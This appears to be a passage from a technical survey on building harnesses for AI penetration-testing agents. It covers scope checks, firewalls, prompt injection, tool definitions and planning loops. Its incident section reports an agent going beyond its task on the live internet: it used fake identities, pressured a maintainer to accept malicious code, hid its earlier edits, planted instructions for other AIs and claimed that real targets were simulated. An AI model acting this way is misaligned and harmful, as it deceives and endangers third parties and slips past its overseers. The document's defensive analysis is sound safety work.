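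A check on permitted targets works best when the tool call has a separate field for the target, which the harness can compare with a list of permitted addresses and refuse if there is no match. The check is much weaker with a plain shell, because the address may be inside a script or may not exist until the script computes it. A website can also redirect a permitted request to a different server. A firewall outside the execution host avoids these problems because it checks the connection itself. A careful developer uses both, with the firewall enforcing the permitted addresses and the harness enforcing limits on actions. The harness can also give the model the reason for a refusal, so the agent doesn't mistake it for a dead server.

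Harnesses can also ask a person for approval, but someone who has to approve hundreds of routine commands in a long run will soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that could take a service down, change data or reach a person. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) likewise calls human oversight critical where an agent could affect sensitive information or operational systems. Happe and Cito suggest a second language model as another possible judge. It can review every command, however many there are, though it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

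Stop conditions end a run that has gone wrong or taken too long. Common ones are limits on steps, time and spending. A harness can also stop at the first attempt to contact an address outside the scope, which ends some runs over innocent mistakes but catches trouble early. Stopping the harness doesn't necessarily stop a program the agent has already started on the execution host, so an emergency stop should also cut that machine's network connection. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which the Australian government published in November, tells organisations to test their shutdown procedures and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly.

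The same guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The model weighs an instruction such as "attack only these machines" against its goal and the rest of its context window. It may misread the instruction, treat it as inapplicable or lose it when the harness shortens the history. A firewall blocks out-of-scope connections regardless of how the model interprets the instruction. The prompt can also be wrong, as it was in Anthropic's four incidents.

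Instructions are still worth giving. After the July incidents, Defense One quoted a company statement that a model's "propensity to compromise infrastructure" falls more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). The figure covers the prompt and harness together, so the prompt's own contribution is unknown. The remaining failures could still reach a third party's server.

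### The AISI incident of July 2026

A July 2026 test by AISI shows why these limits need to be separate. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations.

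AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes two conditions that were central to what followed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure the models' full abilities. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing.

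| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code, and it tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them.

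One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Because some runs had help from earlier ones, nine runs out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this from a fresh start. The runs used separate virtual machines, but they were not independent because the agents could all read and write on the same public website.

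A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test, and it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. No agent escaped, and AISI found no attempt to break out or to attack those systems. The agents reached the outside world through the connection that AISI had given them, so a stricter network policy would have made a difference, but a stronger sandbox of the same kind would not.

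The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and the three-day delay in detection fits her argument.

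#### Causes

AISI attributes the behaviour first to the agents' persistence in trying to solve the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

The task was also hard, and in a number of runs an error in AISI's prompt made it harder by leading the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, but it doesn't consider this a full explanation, because some agents did the same even when they had all the instructions they needed.

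The open internet connection and the lack of monitoring built for the evaluation were also causes. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough. Its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic only afterwards.

Finally, AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or limit their use of the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It is doubtful that instructions would have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where,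 when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other providers.

The people in these tests were simulated, so this evidence can't settle what Mythos 5 believed in July. AISI remains unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Whatever the agent believed, a harness limit that relies on a model's judgment about what is real can fail to protect a real person if the model wrongly concludes that the person is part of the exercise. Human reviewers may also accept an invalid justification if they read only the agent's explanation, so they should see the exact command and its destination as well.

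#### Changes

AISI announced three changes. It would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already had in its other evaluations, and require a specific justification for internet access. It would introduce monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. It would also design evaluations assuming that a capable model may try to act outside its assigned scope, and add checks that the intended solution works.

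It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, AISI reported that it had made all three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluations. It described this as a first phase. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). 1430 KASI's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted internet access in its internal evaluations that October.

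The network controls are probably the most important of the changes, because they work even if the other causes remain. An agent that is persistent, confused by a faulty prompt and convinced that everyone is simulated still can't write to a maintainer without a route to GitHub. Monitoring gives weaker protection, since it has to recognise a harmful action in time. In its later post on the incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI also takes the view that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The problem persists in newer models. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

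### Text from the target is untrusted

Network rules control where an agent can send data, but they offer little protection against the data that comes back. A penetration-testing agent has to read that data, and someone else may have written it. A web page, file or error message can contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

Prompt injection can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the results of its tool calls as one sequence of tokens. An ordinary program that downloads a web page just stores the text, but a model may follow instructions in it. The harness can mark which tokens came from the operator and which came from tools, and developers train models to respect the marks, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will treat text from a web page only as information.

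Penetration-testing agents are unusually exposed to planted instructions. They look for clues in parts of a page that an ordinary visitor would never notice, and their tools and passwords make them worth misleading. A defender might plant text to waste an agent's time, and an intruder already in the network might try to redirect the agent toward a system outside the scope.

The AISI incident is some indirect evidence that outside text can steer an agent. Later agents that found an earlier agent's messages on GitHub acted on them, although no operator had told them to. Those messages offered help with the agents' task, so an instruction that worked against the task might have had less effect.

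A harness can reduce the risk by labelling everything from the target as data and by accepting tool calls only from the model's own reply, not from text inside a tool result. Summaries can undo the labelling if a second model condenses a long page and repeats a planted instruction as a finding. The main model then receives the instruction in the harness's own wording, with no sign of where it came from. If the harness saves that text to long-term memory, it may carry the instruction into later sessions.

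Labels work only if the model heeds them, so limiting what a misled agent can do is more reliable. If text on a page leads the agent to attack another company, the firewall blocks the connection. If it leads the agent to try to hand over the credentials for the model provider, the agent can't find them, because they are on the harness host. These limits don't help when the harm stays inside the scope. For example, a planted note that describes a vulnerable server as already repaired could lead the agent to skip it and leave the weakness out of the client's report.

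## Tool definitions

A model can request only the actions that the harness describes to it in tool definitions. The harness usually sends all the definitions each time it queries the model, and they take up part of the context window. The model uses a definition to decide whether a tool suits the task and how to call it. The harness uses the same definition to check the call before running the tool.

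### The parts of a definition

The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for connecting models to tools, and the *Tools* part of its specification (2026) gives the usual fields of a tool definition. A name identifies the tool, and a description explains in ordinary language what it does. An input schema lists the parameters and their types, such as text or whole number, and an optional output schema sets the structure of the result. In PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues also give each tool preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, the effects to expect afterward.

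Suppose a client has authorised tests of one website, shop.example, and the developer wants a tool that only reads its pages. The definition could look like this:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Name | read_page |
| Description | Fetches one page from an approved site and returns its text. Cannot log in or submit forms. |
| Parameters | address: text, required. max_characters: whole number from 1 to 20,000, optional, normally 5,000. |
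| Validation | The address has the right form, and its site is on the approved list. |
| Returned structure | The page's address, the server's status code, the text, its full length, and whether the harness cut it short |
| Before use | The current time is within the hours agreed with the client. |
| After use | The agent has the text. The site is unchanged apart from its access log. |

The second sentence of the description saves the model from trying to log in with a tool that can't do it. The types catch a word where a number should be, but they can't catch a forbidden site, because its address is perfectly good text. That takes a validation rule. Three calls show the difference:

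| Call | Arguments | What the harness does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | address: shop.example/returns; max_characters: 2000 | Fetches the page | Status 200 and the first 2,000 of 6,400 characters, marked as cut short |
| Malformed | max_characters: "all" | Sends no request | An error: address is missing, and max_characters must be a whole number from 1 to 20,000 |
| Out of scope | address: payments.example/returns | Sends no request | An error: payments.example is not on the approved list, and rewording the address will not help |

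The model should correct a malformed call and try again, but abandon an out-of-scope one. If both calls returned only "error", the model might try several variations of the forbidden address. The harness also has to check the address of any redirect before following it.

The Model Context Protocol specification separates errors in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from errors inside a tool, such as a date in the wrong format. It recommends passing tool errors to the model, because the message often contains what the model needs to fix the call. Passing on request errors is optional, since models are less likely to recover from them.

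The returned structure also affects what the model does next. In the valid call, the result shows that the model has received less than a third of the page and can request more. The harness can read the status code from its own field instead of searching the text for it. But the structure can leave out useful information. If read_page returned only "success" or "failure", the model would never receive an error page that named the software behind the site.

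Preconditions matter more for tools that do more than read. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a review of 111 studies recommends recording every password or other credential an agent finds, along with its source, its owner, the target where the agent may try it, its expiry date and the authorised way to test it. A login tool could require the model to supply these details, but the model might make them up. Looking them up in the harness's own records, and blocking the login if any are missing, would be safer.

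The same review recommends that testing systems restore every file, permission and scheduled task that an agent changes. Postconditions can help by giving the harness a list of expected changes to undo, but the list may be wrong if the tool failed partway through or changed something else.

Some tools also depend on earlier calls. For example, a tool that clicks a button needs an open browser. The Model Context Protocol specification suggests that the tool for opening the browser return a handle, a short identifier that the model includes in later calls. If the browser has closed, the next call should fail with an error explaining that it closed, so the model can open a new one. The specification also suggests stating the handle's lifetime in the tool description, where the model can see it before it starts.

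### One shell or many specialised tools

A general shell needs only a short definition because it takes a command as text and returns the output. The rest of the interface is the command language, which models learn to use well during training. Peng and colleagues point out that AI companies compete on coding ability, so new models tend to improve at this kind of work with no effort from the harness developer. A shell also lets the agent combine programs in ways that no tool designer planned for.

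Peng and colleagues compared 13 purpose-built penetration-testing systems with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, on 22 XBOW challenges, using DeepSeek-v3.2 as the model for all of them. The coding agents had a Kali Linux terminal and a short prompt. They scored 69 and 72 out of 130 points, higher than most purpose-built systems, though the best of those scored 88. On the hard challenges, each coding agent succeeded in only one of eight runs.

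Tinyctfer, a purpose-built system that runs on Claude Code, scored lower than plain Claude Code. It had to write a Python script to test each idea, whereas the plain agent could send a web request with one command and read the reply immediately. On one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded a failed attempt only as "blocked", while the plain agent saw the server's full message, which named the rejected input. A specialised tool can therefore do worse than a shell if it adds steps or hides feedback.

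One reason to use specialised tools is to avoid errors in command syntax. Missing tools and wrong command syntax caused about a quarter of the failures that Deng and colleagues examined. With a typed tool, the model supplies a few values, and the harness checks them and builds the command. PentestGPT v2 has typed interfaces for 38 security tools. These interfaces also turn each program's output into a fixed structure, so the model doesn't have to interpret raw scanner text.

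Somebody has to write and maintain each of these interfaces, and some programs suit them better than others. *Agentic Security* (2026) scores the engineering, organisational, legal and maintenance burden of running each tool unattended, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It rates sqlmap, which tests websites for database weaknesses, as one of the few tools whose output an agent can rely on without a separate step to interpret it. The browser-automation tool Playwright has a similar average score (1.00, against 1.25 for sqlmap), but its burden is all in engineering and maintenance, while sqlmap's highest score is for legal burden. The study recommends combining such tools, so that the browser logs in and collects a list of pages for the scanner to test.

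Specialised tools also make limits easier to enforce, because the harness can check an address field more reliably than it can check a shell script. But a limit holds only if the agent has no other way to do what the limit forbids. An agent with both read_page and an unrestricted shell can use the shell to fetch any page that read_page blocks, unless a firewall blocks the connection.

The best choice of tools may depend on the model. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 tended to write Python scripts, while DeepSeek-v3.2 tended to run terminal commands directly. In XBow-Comp, Python made up 32% of GPT-5.2's calls, and the model scored 55. In CTFSOLVER, which has a richer set of built-in tools, Python's share fell to 3% and the score rose to 74. They attribute the improvement to the richer tools. This is plausible, but the two systems differ in other ways. XBow-Comp ends a run whenever the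 model replies without calling a tool, which often cut GPT-5.2's runs short.

### Shared tools and reusable skills

A tool written for one harness often won't work in another, because each has its own way of describing and running tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared format that avoids this problem. A tool developer runs a program called a server, and the harness contains a client that gets the tool definitions from the server. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Any harness with an MCP client can use the same server.

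The Model Context Protocol's main software kits have close to half a billion monthly downloads, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version removed sessions, so a tool that has to remember something between calls now needs an explicit handle. A server can also pause a call to request a missing value or a person's confirmation, which is useful before deleting data.

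In penetration testing, separate servers can limit which tools an agent has in each phase. Peng and colleagues describe PTFusion, a system that gives its reconnaissance role one server and its attack role another, so the reconnaissance role has no attack tools to misuse.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how tools connect to a harness, but it can't ensure that they are good or safe. A server's tool definitions go into the model's prompt, so a malicious server could put misleading instructions there. Definitions may also include annotations about a tool's behaviour, such as a "read-only" label. The MCP specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A harness therefore shouldn't skip human approval just because a tool from an unknown server is labelled read-only.

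A tool usually performs one action, while a skill is a reusable procedure for a larger task. A skill may contain written instructions, scripts and the order in which to use several tools. According to Peng and colleagues, the harness first loads only a short summary of each skill and adds the full procedure when a task needs it, which saves space in the context window. The skills in PentestGPT v2 also include alternatives to try if the preferred tool fails, and they combine the results of several tools into one finding.

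### Tool count and tool quality

Peng and colleagues tested the effect of tool count by running the penetration-testing system CyberStrikeAI with 30 tools and with 115. Each version attempted the 22 challenges twice. A successful run earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one.

| Difficulty | 30 tools | 115 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28 points (14 of 18 runs) | 32 points (16 of 18) |
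| Medium | 27 points (9 of 18) | 21 points (7 of 18) |
| Hard | 0 points (0 of 8) | 5 points (1 of 8) |
| Total | 55 points (23 of 44) | 58 points (24 of 44) |

The larger set won by a single successful run. The researchers attribute the gap to chance rather than to the number of tools.

The agents behaved differently, however. With 115 tools, specialised security tools (excluding the main web-request tool) received 19.6% of calls on easy challenges, 33.5% on medium ones and 40.6% on hard ones. With 30 tools, they received less than 8% of calls on easy and medium challenges. The agent wrote more of its own code instead, and Python's share of calls rose from 11.2% on easy challenges to 29.3% on medium ones.

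Writing code was evidently a good enough substitute for specialised tools on the medium challenges, where the agent with the smaller tool set did slightly better. Peng and colleagues conclude that code can't replace those tools on hard challenges, because the agent with the smaller set solved none of them. This evidence is weak, because the agent with the larger set solved only one in eight runs. Both versions may have been too limited for the hard challenges, whatever their tools.

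A larger set of tools can also make the right one easier to miss. On one cross-site scripting challenge, the 115-tool version never called its tool for that weakness. It used general tools for most of its steps and failed, while the 30-tool version solved the challenge.

Studies outside security suggest that large tool sets can take up many tokens and slow tool selection. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each, before the agent had read the user's request. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), definitions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks used between 56,000 and 166,000 tokens, depending on the model's tokenizer. With those tools, one model took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its arguments.

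Tool descriptions add up over a long run because they are sent with every call to the model. Peng and colleagues found that SickHackShark's tool descriptions took up about 7,000 tokens, and that the system made an average of 155 tool calls for each easy challenge it solved. If each tool call needed its own call to the model, the descriptions alone would account for about 1.1 million tokens per challenge. Providers can often reuse unchanged prompt text and charge less for it, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends listing tools in a fixed order to make this easier. The reused text still takes up space in the context window.

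The other reason is confusion between tools. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the model chose wrong tools and wrote invalid calls more often as the definitions filled more of the context window. The share of cases in which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites two other studies in which accuracy fell as the tool set grew or gained similar tools. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), which covers scientific problems, expanding a library from 100 to 500 tools didn't consistently improve performance and sometimes reduced it. Near-duplicates, such as two calculators with slightly different assumptions, made it harder to find the right tool.

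Better definitions can reduce this confusion without removing any tools. *JTPRO* (2026) tested a method that improves an agent's prompt and its tool definitions together. When the number of tools doubled from 500 to 1,000, models mainly got worse at choosing the right tool, but they still filled in the parameters well when they chose correctly. With 1,000 tools, the method raised the overall success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini by 13.2 percentage points. Because the method also changed the prompt, this gain can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

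Deng and colleagues found a similar effect in security. They gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it lacked, and its success rate on the XBOW challenges rose from 27% to 38%. In PentestGPT v2, adding the full tool layer to a plain shell raised the rate from 54% to 68% but did not improve results on the GOAD network. The tool layer includes typed interfaces, skills and a searchable library of documentation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the typed interfaces.

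These results don't conflict, because tool count and tool quality are different questions. Peng and colleagues changed the number of tools in one system and saw almost no effect. Deng and colleagues improved how agents use tools and saw a clear gain on short tasks, but they also added tools that a plain shell agent may have lacked. Measuring quality alone would require keeping the same underlying programs and changing only their definitions. Until someone does this for penetration testing, it seems sensible to start with a shell and add a specialised tool when agents repeatedly fail at a particular job.

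### High-level actions in Incalmo

Most specialised tools correspond to a single program, but *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) defines tools that correspond to whole stages of an attack. The model can request five high-level actions: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and copy data out. For each action, an ordinary program with no language model selects and runs the necessary commands.

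The model makes its requests by writing a short Python function. The function can return a list of actions or query a structured record of the network. For example, the model can look up every known external network and request a scan of each one. The harness carries out the actions, updates the record and returns the results, and the model then decides what to do next. The model never has to write the scanning command or read the scanner's raw output.

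Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, expanding the ten-network benchmark from an earlier version of the work. They ran five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network. The strongest baseline used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a plain shell and a prompt written with help from a security expert. Incalmo reached a target machine or data set in 37 of the 40 networks, and the baseline did so in 3. Markovic reports that the review of 111 studies cites this result as an example of a system doing much better than others in the lab.

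A network counted as a success if the system reached at least one target in at least one of the five trials. By stricter measures, Incalmo succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and reached every target on only 9. The baseline did neither on any network.

The conditions favoured Incalmo in some ways. The networks had no defenders and contained only known weaknesses, and the same researchers built both the system and the benchmark. Incalmo also came with a library of ready-made exploits, while the shell agent often wrote its own commands. In the researchers' analysis of a smaller set of networks, the shell agent used incorrect commands in 6% to 41% of its relevant tasks, depending on the model and network. It also spent much of its effort on tasks that couldn't help, so incorrect commands were only part of the problem.

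An ablation shows that the ready-made commands don't explain the whole advantage. Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level actions with 19 low-level ones that mirrored the commands in Incalmo's library, and kept the model's access to the network record. This version failed on all ten networks they tried, with all ten models. The model still had prewritten commands, but it had to assemble the stages itself. When the researchers kept the five actions but removed access to the record, Incalmo still worked but succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model.

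They also replaced all five programs that carry out the actions with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, each limited to ten exchanges per task. They tried this on three networks, and the system failed every time. When they replaced only the program for moving between machines, the system succeeded on all three. A model can evidently handle some of the detailed work, but the attack may fail if every stage depends on it.

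High-level actions can also hide details that the planning model needs. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, it needed to scan from both inside and outside the network, and the model didn't seem to account for the different results these scans could give. A clearer description of the scan action might help, though Singer and colleagues propose improving the service that suggests attack paths. In other runs, the model reached one target and stopped, although querying that service would have shown more paths to explore.

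The need for high-level actions may be shrinking as models improve. Incalmo's baselines used models from 2025 or earlier, and Cochise has since taken over the whole GOAD network in some runs with newer models and only a shell. GOAD has just five machines, so the results aren't directly comparable. Rerunning the shell baseline on Incalmo's 40 networks with a current model would show how much of the gap remains.

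## Reasoning loops and planning

In the simplest harnesses, the model decides afresh at every step what to do next. Others keep an explicit plan outside the model, and a few let an ordinary program make part of the decision.

### The ReAct loop

The usual starting point is ReAct (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022). An agent chooses its next action based on its context, the record of everything it has observed and done so far. At step t, the context is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. ReAct also lets the agent write thoughts in ordinary language. A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no result, but the harness adds it to the context, where it can influence the next action.

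In an invented training puzzle, for example, a room contains two boxes and a chest, and the agent has to find the word inside the chest. It can look at things and try to open them.

| Turn | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I don't know what is here. | Look around | A blue box, a green box and a chest, all closed |
| 2 | The word is in the chest, so I'll try that first. | Open the chest | The chest needs a three-digit number. |
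| 3 | One of the boxes may contain the number. | Open the blue box | The blue box needs a brass key. |
| 4 | I have no key, so I'll try the other box. | Open the green box | It contains a brass key. |
| 5 | The key should fit the blue box from turn 3. | Open the blue box with the key | A card that reads "417, from the right" |

The agent had no plan before turn 1. It based each thought on the latest result, and in turn 5 it also connected that result to something from turn 3. Connecting results across turns is easy when the whole history is a few lines long, but much harder over hundreds of calls.

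Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They compared it with a model that reasoned but couldn't look anything up, and examined 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's, evidently because ReAct could look facts up.

Reasoning errors, however, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In these cases, the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and couldn't break out of the loop. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that found nothing useful, after which the model struggled to change its approach. That difficulty is worrying for penetration testing, where most actions return a closed port or an uninformative error.

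*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the reason for ReAct's success. Early ReAct prompts included worked examples. On a set of simulated household tasks, the study found that performance depended on how similar the examples were to the task, rather than on mixing thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt performance. Recent coding agents can do well with a short prompt, so this dependence may matter less now, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that the written thoughts account for all of the loop's success.

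### Reflection

Suppose the agent in the puzzle enters 417 and the chest stays shut. In a plain loop, the agent might enter 417 again or start guessing. With reflection, the harness prompts the model to review the failure before it tries again. The model may then notice that the card says to read the number from the right, and enter 714.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the process of retrying a task among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a third model writes a short lesson that goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The researchers added these roles to a ReAct agent and tested it on 134 household tasks in a text game. A simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took too many actions. The agent solved 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds. An agent that retried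 without reflecting stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round.

Reflection depends on knowing whether the attempt failed. On 50 hard programming problems, Shinn and colleagues compared four versions of a GPT-4 agent:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model couldn't tell whether its program was correct, so it kept editing and made some programs worse. The differences are small (four problems each), but the same weakness appeared on another set of problems, where 16% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong. Reflection lowered the overall score on that set from 80% to 77%.

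Reflection also did little for tasks that require wide exploration. On a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful. A model can explain why a search failed without being able to suggest a better one. Penetration testers often face this problem, since a failed attempt may rule out one weakness without showing where to look next.

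These results are also difficult to apply to security because Shinn and colleagues' harness reset the household game before each new attempt, which a penetration tester usually can't do with a client's network.

Security harnesses have had trouble making use of reflection. Peng and colleagues distinguish feedback that corrects a single command from feedback that changes the plan. In Cruiser, one of the systems they tested, a separate reflecting model suggests the next four steps. The agent usually takes only the first before the reflecting model writes four more, so the context fills up with nearly identical suggestions that add less each time. In CHYing, another system, the planner gives new advice every three rounds or when the agent gets stuck, but the system's poor memory makes it hard to keep using that advice.

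### Forms of explicit plan

In a plain loop, any plan exists only as text the model wrote earlier in its history. A harness with explicit planning keeps a separate record of what the agent has tried and what remains. Most of these records take one of four forms, which differ mainly in how they handle dead ends and discoveries that make an old path worth retrying.

| Form | What it stores | At a dead end | When a discovery reopens an old path |
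|---|---|---|---|
| Linear list | Steps in order | The agent retries the step, skips it or rewrites the list | The model has to remember the old step and put it back on the list |
| State machine | Phases, with rules for moving between them | A rule can send the agent back to an earlier phase | The agent can return if the designer wrote a rule for it |
| Task tree | A goal that branches into alternative tasks | The agent goes back to the last choice and takes another branch | The old branch still exists, but a discovery on another branch may not reach it |
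| Graph | Tasks or facts, with links showing what depends on what | The agent marks the task as failed and picks another whose requirements are met | A link from the new fact to the old task can make the task available again |

In the puzzle, an agent with a linear list might cross off the blue box in turn 3 and never return to it. A graph could record that the blue box needs a brass key, so finding the key would put the box back among the available tasks.

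The simplest linear plan is a fixed sequence of phases. PentestAgent, for example, gathers information, analyses vulnerabilities and then exploits them. A fixed sequence is easy to follow and keeps the agent from skipping a phase. But a tester who gains access to a new machine often needs to go back to gathering information, and a one-way sequence doesn't allow that.

AutoPT uses a state machine with five states: scanning, selecting, reconnaissance, exploitation and checking. The result of each state determines whether the agent moves forward or goes back. These transition rules make the agent's behaviour predictable, but a state records only the current phase of the run, so if the agent has found 20 services, the harness needs a separate record of which ones it has examined.

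PentestGPT (2023) popularized the task tree. It assisted a human tester, who ran the commands and returned the output. One module condensed the output, and another used the summary to update the tree and choose the next task. The tree was text, so the model could damage it while rewriting it. In PentestGPT v2, an ordinary program maintains the tree. Other systems also attach memories to the tree's nodes. Trees can become very large on a big network, and sharing information between branches is awkward because each node has only one parent.

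Graphs handle this better but have their own problems. VulnBot builds a graph for each of three phases and goes through the phases in a fixed order, so rearranging the tasks in the scanning graph won't recover something it missed during reconnaissance. An agent can also ignore what its graph contains. LuaN1ao keeps one graph of tasks and another of findings, which several agents share. In one challenge, it gained higher privileges and kept trying to go further without using important information it had seen on the site's home page. If a model adds an invented finding to a graph, later tasks may depend on it.

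The timing of the plan matters too. The newmapta system sometimes plans before it knows much about the target. Peng and colleagues found that the resulting plans were often so general that the developer could have put them in the prompt: gather information, identify weaknesses, exploit them, gain privileges. CHYing runs a scripted survey of the target before planning, so the planner has specific information to use. But the script doesn't search for hidden folders, so the initial plan focuses on the address the agent started with.

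### Capability gaps and complexity barriers

Deng and colleagues used their 200 failed runs to find out how much planning contributes to failure. They sorted the failures into two categories:

- **Capability gaps (42%).** The agent chose a sensible approach but lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax, misread the output or didn't know enough about the technique.
- **Complexity barriers (58%).** The agent had adequate tools and knowledge, as its earlier successful calls showed, but couldn't find its way through the task.

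The complexity barriers had four causes. The agent forgot context in 18% of all failures. In 16%, it committed prematurely to one path, pursuing it in depth without surveying the alternatives. In 12%, it balanced exploring and acting poorly, typically by gathering information indefinitely and never using it. In another 12%, it completed individual stages but failed to connect them into an attack.

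How much better tools help depends on the length of the task. On the short XBOW challenges, better tools resolved 68% of failures. On GOAD, where an attack has to pass through several machines, 79% of failures persisted regardless of tools. A developer who tests only on short challenges could therefore conclude that the harness just needs more tools.

Deng and colleagues trace the complexity barriers to a single root cause, the agents' inability to estimate how difficult a task is while they are working on it. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30 has little basis for deciding when to leave it. This explains premature commitment well and endless reconnaissance almost as well. It is less convincing for forgotten context, because an agent could judge the difficulty of a login correctly and still forget the password. Deng and colleagues' own system includes a separate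 memory for this, which suggests that estimating difficulty is only part of the solution.

### Estimating difficulty during a run

PentestGPT v2 estimates the difficulty of each path from four signals:

- **Remaining distance:** how many more steps the path seems to need.
- **Strength of evidence:** how well the agent's findings support the path, from a guess based on a common pattern to a password that has worked.
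- **Context load:** how much of the context window is already full, since models tend to reason less well and overlook more as it fills.
- **Past success:** how often actions on this path have worked so far.

The harness combines the signals into one estimate of a path's difficulty. If the path looks difficult, the agent gathers more information. If it looks easy, the agent acts on what it has. If the estimate falls in between, the harness shows it to the model and lets the model choose. The harness drops a path that still looks very difficult after repeated attempts, but reconsiders it if the agent finds a password or other credential that might help.

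Only the remaining distance depends directly on the model's ability to predict the future. In a pilot study of 50 runs, the model's estimates were off by an average of 4.2 steps, which is a large error when many attacks take fewer than ten. The model was better at ranking paths, with a correlation of 0.71 between the estimated and actual order. The harness therefore uses the estimates only to compare paths.

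Deng and colleagues compared the search behaviour of PentestGPT v2 with that of the original on the 13 machines of the PentestGPT benchmark:

| Average per machine | Original PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps along a path before changing course | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Backtrack rate | 8% | 34% |
| Successful changes of course | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The number of successful changes is the most important of these results, because an agent could produce the others by giving up too easily. On a machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT obtained password hashes and failed 47 times to crack one of them. PentestGPT v2 started the same way, but its repeated failures raised its difficulty estimate, and it looked for another way past the login. It found one with the help of its documentation library, so better planning doesn't fully explain the success. The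 two systems also differ in their tools and memory, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

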